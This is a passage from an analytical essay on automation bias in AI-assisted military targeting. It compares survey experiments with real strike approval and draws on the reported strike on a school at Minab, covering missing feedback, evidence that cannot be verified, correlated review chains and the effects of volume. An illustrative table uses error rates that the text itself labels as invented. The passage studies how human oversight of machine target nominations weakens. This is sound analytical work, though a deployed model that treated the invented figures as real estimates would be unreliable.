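Participants in the aircraft, robot and missile-warning experiments worked through five to twelve cases. Military staff may use the same software every day for months. The artillery targeter in Manson's account became less sceptical as he used the software, a change that an hour-long experiment could not have shown.

Long use could also make people more careful by exposing them to the system's mistakes, but that depends on whether anyone tells them how their strikes turned out. Lewis considers the lack of checking afterwards a bigger risk than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. After Minab, the military had not ordered the third and most thorough stage of its standard damage review by early July, according to Cohen's sources. A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation was meant to replace it. CENTCOM also restricted access to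 interviews with the people involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from those interviews.

Without such feedback, officers learn from experience mainly that the software is fast and convenient. They may count every strike that nobody questions as a success, and so come to trust the system more even if it hasn't become more accurate.

Software updates make this harder. After Minab, Palantir added features to check the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some. The features should prevent some mistakes, but they also give users a better reason to assume that a target without a warning has no problems, the assumption that reportedly failed at Minab.

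### Answers that nobody can check on the screen

In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the wing and tail with a guide. Some military advice is just as easy to check. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, gives the example of software that identifies a tank. An operator can look at the sensor data and see whether the software is right. He contrasts this with an assessment of an enemy's intentions, which nobody can verify in advance and people may still disagree about afterwards.

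In many strike decisions, officers can check only part of the evidence for themselves. Video can show that a man is entering a house, but not that he belongs to an armed group. An image can show that a building exists, but the evidence of how it is used may come from a source the officer will never meet. Participants in the aircraft experiment changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, where checking was sometimes impossible, so officers would probably defer more when they can't see the answer for themselves.

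Less of officers' deference to machine nominations would count as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition. An officer who accepts a wrong nomination because the contrary report is in a separate system has made a mistake, but not necessarily because of bias. The aircraft task isolates bias well because it removes this kind of uncertainty, but removing it also makes the task less like most intelligence work.

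### No consequences against legal responsibility

In the experiments, nobody died if a participant misidentified an aircraft. Commanders have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever the software recommends. Torpey reports that United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the United States failed in that duty at Minab and committed a war crime.

Accountability can reduce automation bias. In a 2000 study of a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The survey experiments may therefore overstate how readily officers accountable for a strike would accept wrong advice.

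The benefit of accountability depends on what officers expect to answer for. If their superiors ask how many targets they processed, accountability could encourage quick approval. Refusing a genuine target also has consequences, because an enemy launcher may survive to fire on friendly troops. An officer may find it easier to explain a mistake the software also made than a decision to overrule it. Legal responsibility should make officers try harder to be right, but it doesn't always make them more sceptical of the machine.

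### One person against a chain of command

Participants decided alone, whereas several people review a real target. More reviewers can catch more mistakes if their checks are independent. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander would each miss 20% of wrong nominations. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.8% would get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three looked at the same faulty record and reached the same conclusion, 20% would get through, the same as with one reviewer.

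The checks at Minab do not appear to have been independent. According to a CNN report carried by KSL (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*), CENTCOM created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder reports that staff had reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database.

Software can further weaken a chain of checks if each person assumes that the software has already done the checking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn of this, and Talbert calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. Stanley hopes that people and machines will catch each other's mistakes, but they can do so only if the people use evidence that didn't come from the machine.

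Commanders can also tell their staff to hurry. Torpey reports that the pace of the first day in Iran left less time for additional confirmation. The aircraft task had a time limit too, but it was the same for every participant, and no superior was waiting for the answer. Talbert points out that software can add pressure by making approval the default, as when questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one. Such orders and software would probably increase reliance on the system even among officers who trust it no more than the participants did.

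### How the same tendency produces more mistakes

A survey experiment measures a rate, but the harm in a war depends on a number. The expected number of wrongly approved targets is:

nominations × share that are wrong × share of wrong nominations that officers approve

If 5% of nominations are wrong and officers approve 20% of the wrong ones, they wrongly approve one nomination in every 100.

| Nominations reviewed per day | Wrong nominations | Wrongly approved per day | Wrongly approved in 38 days |
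|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 |
| **100** | 5 | 1 | 38 |
| **340** | 17 | 3.4 | 129 |
| **1,000** | 50 | 10 | 380 |

The officers behave the same way in every row. An experiment would give them the same score for automation bias, although the largest operation wrongly approves 100 times as many targets as the smallest. The row for 340 matches the average daily number of strikes in the Iran war, but the error rates are invented, so the table does not estimate how many US strikes were mistaken.

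If better software got only 1% of nominations wrong, 1,000 nominations a day would lead to two wrong approvals instead of ten, provided officers still caught the same share of errors. But if they responded to the improvement by approving everything, the number would return to ten, because they would approve every wrong nomination instead of a fifth of them.

The 20% is also unlikely to stay constant as volume rises. Ten reviewers who each work ten hours a day have 100 hours between them, which is ten hours per nomination if there are 10 a day but only six minutes if there are 1,000. If nominations increase faster than the number of reviewers, the reviewers will probably miss a larger share of the wrong ones.

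Some of the wrong approvals in this calculation would happen even without automation bias, because nobody could have known the target was wrong. Human analysts also nominate wrong targets, so measuring the machine's contribution would require knowing how many mistakes the same force would make without it, including any from striking too few targets or striking too late.

### The experiments and the jobs they resemble

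Of the main experiments, only the Israeli ones had military personnel use intelligence from an AI to judge strikes. The tasks in the others resemble the work of different military or political roles.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Adviser | Main measure | Closest real role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Horowitz and Kahn** | 9,016 adults in nine countries | Identify aircraft | AI or human analyst | Changed answers | Junior operator confirming an identification |
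| **Kahn and colleagues** | 236 West Point cadets and 702 civilians | Identify aircraft | AI or human analyst | Wrong advice followed and right advice rejected | Junior operator confirming an identification |
| ***Black Box Warfare*** | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Judge proposed strikes | AI or human intelligence officers | Willingness to approve | Officer approving a machine-nominated target |
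| **Holbrook and colleagues** | 558 American students and other adults | Identify people from memory, then fire or withdraw | Robot giving random advice | Reversed judgements | Drone operator with uncertain information |
| **Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues** | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | AI labels on video | Correct decisions | Gunner using a remote weapon |
| **Lushenko's conjoint experiment** | Nearly 100 senior US officers | Rate descriptions of AI systems | None | Stated trust | Officer deciding whether to adopt a system |
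| **Tao** | 113 people, mostly without relevant expertise | Decide whether to launch a nuclear strike | AI risk assessment | Launches and estimated risk | Leader responding to a missile warning |
| **Schwartz and Horowitz** | More than 100 UK MPs and more than 1,000 citizens | Respond to a nuclear threat | None | Belief in the threat and willingness to back down | Politician facing an enemy's automated system |
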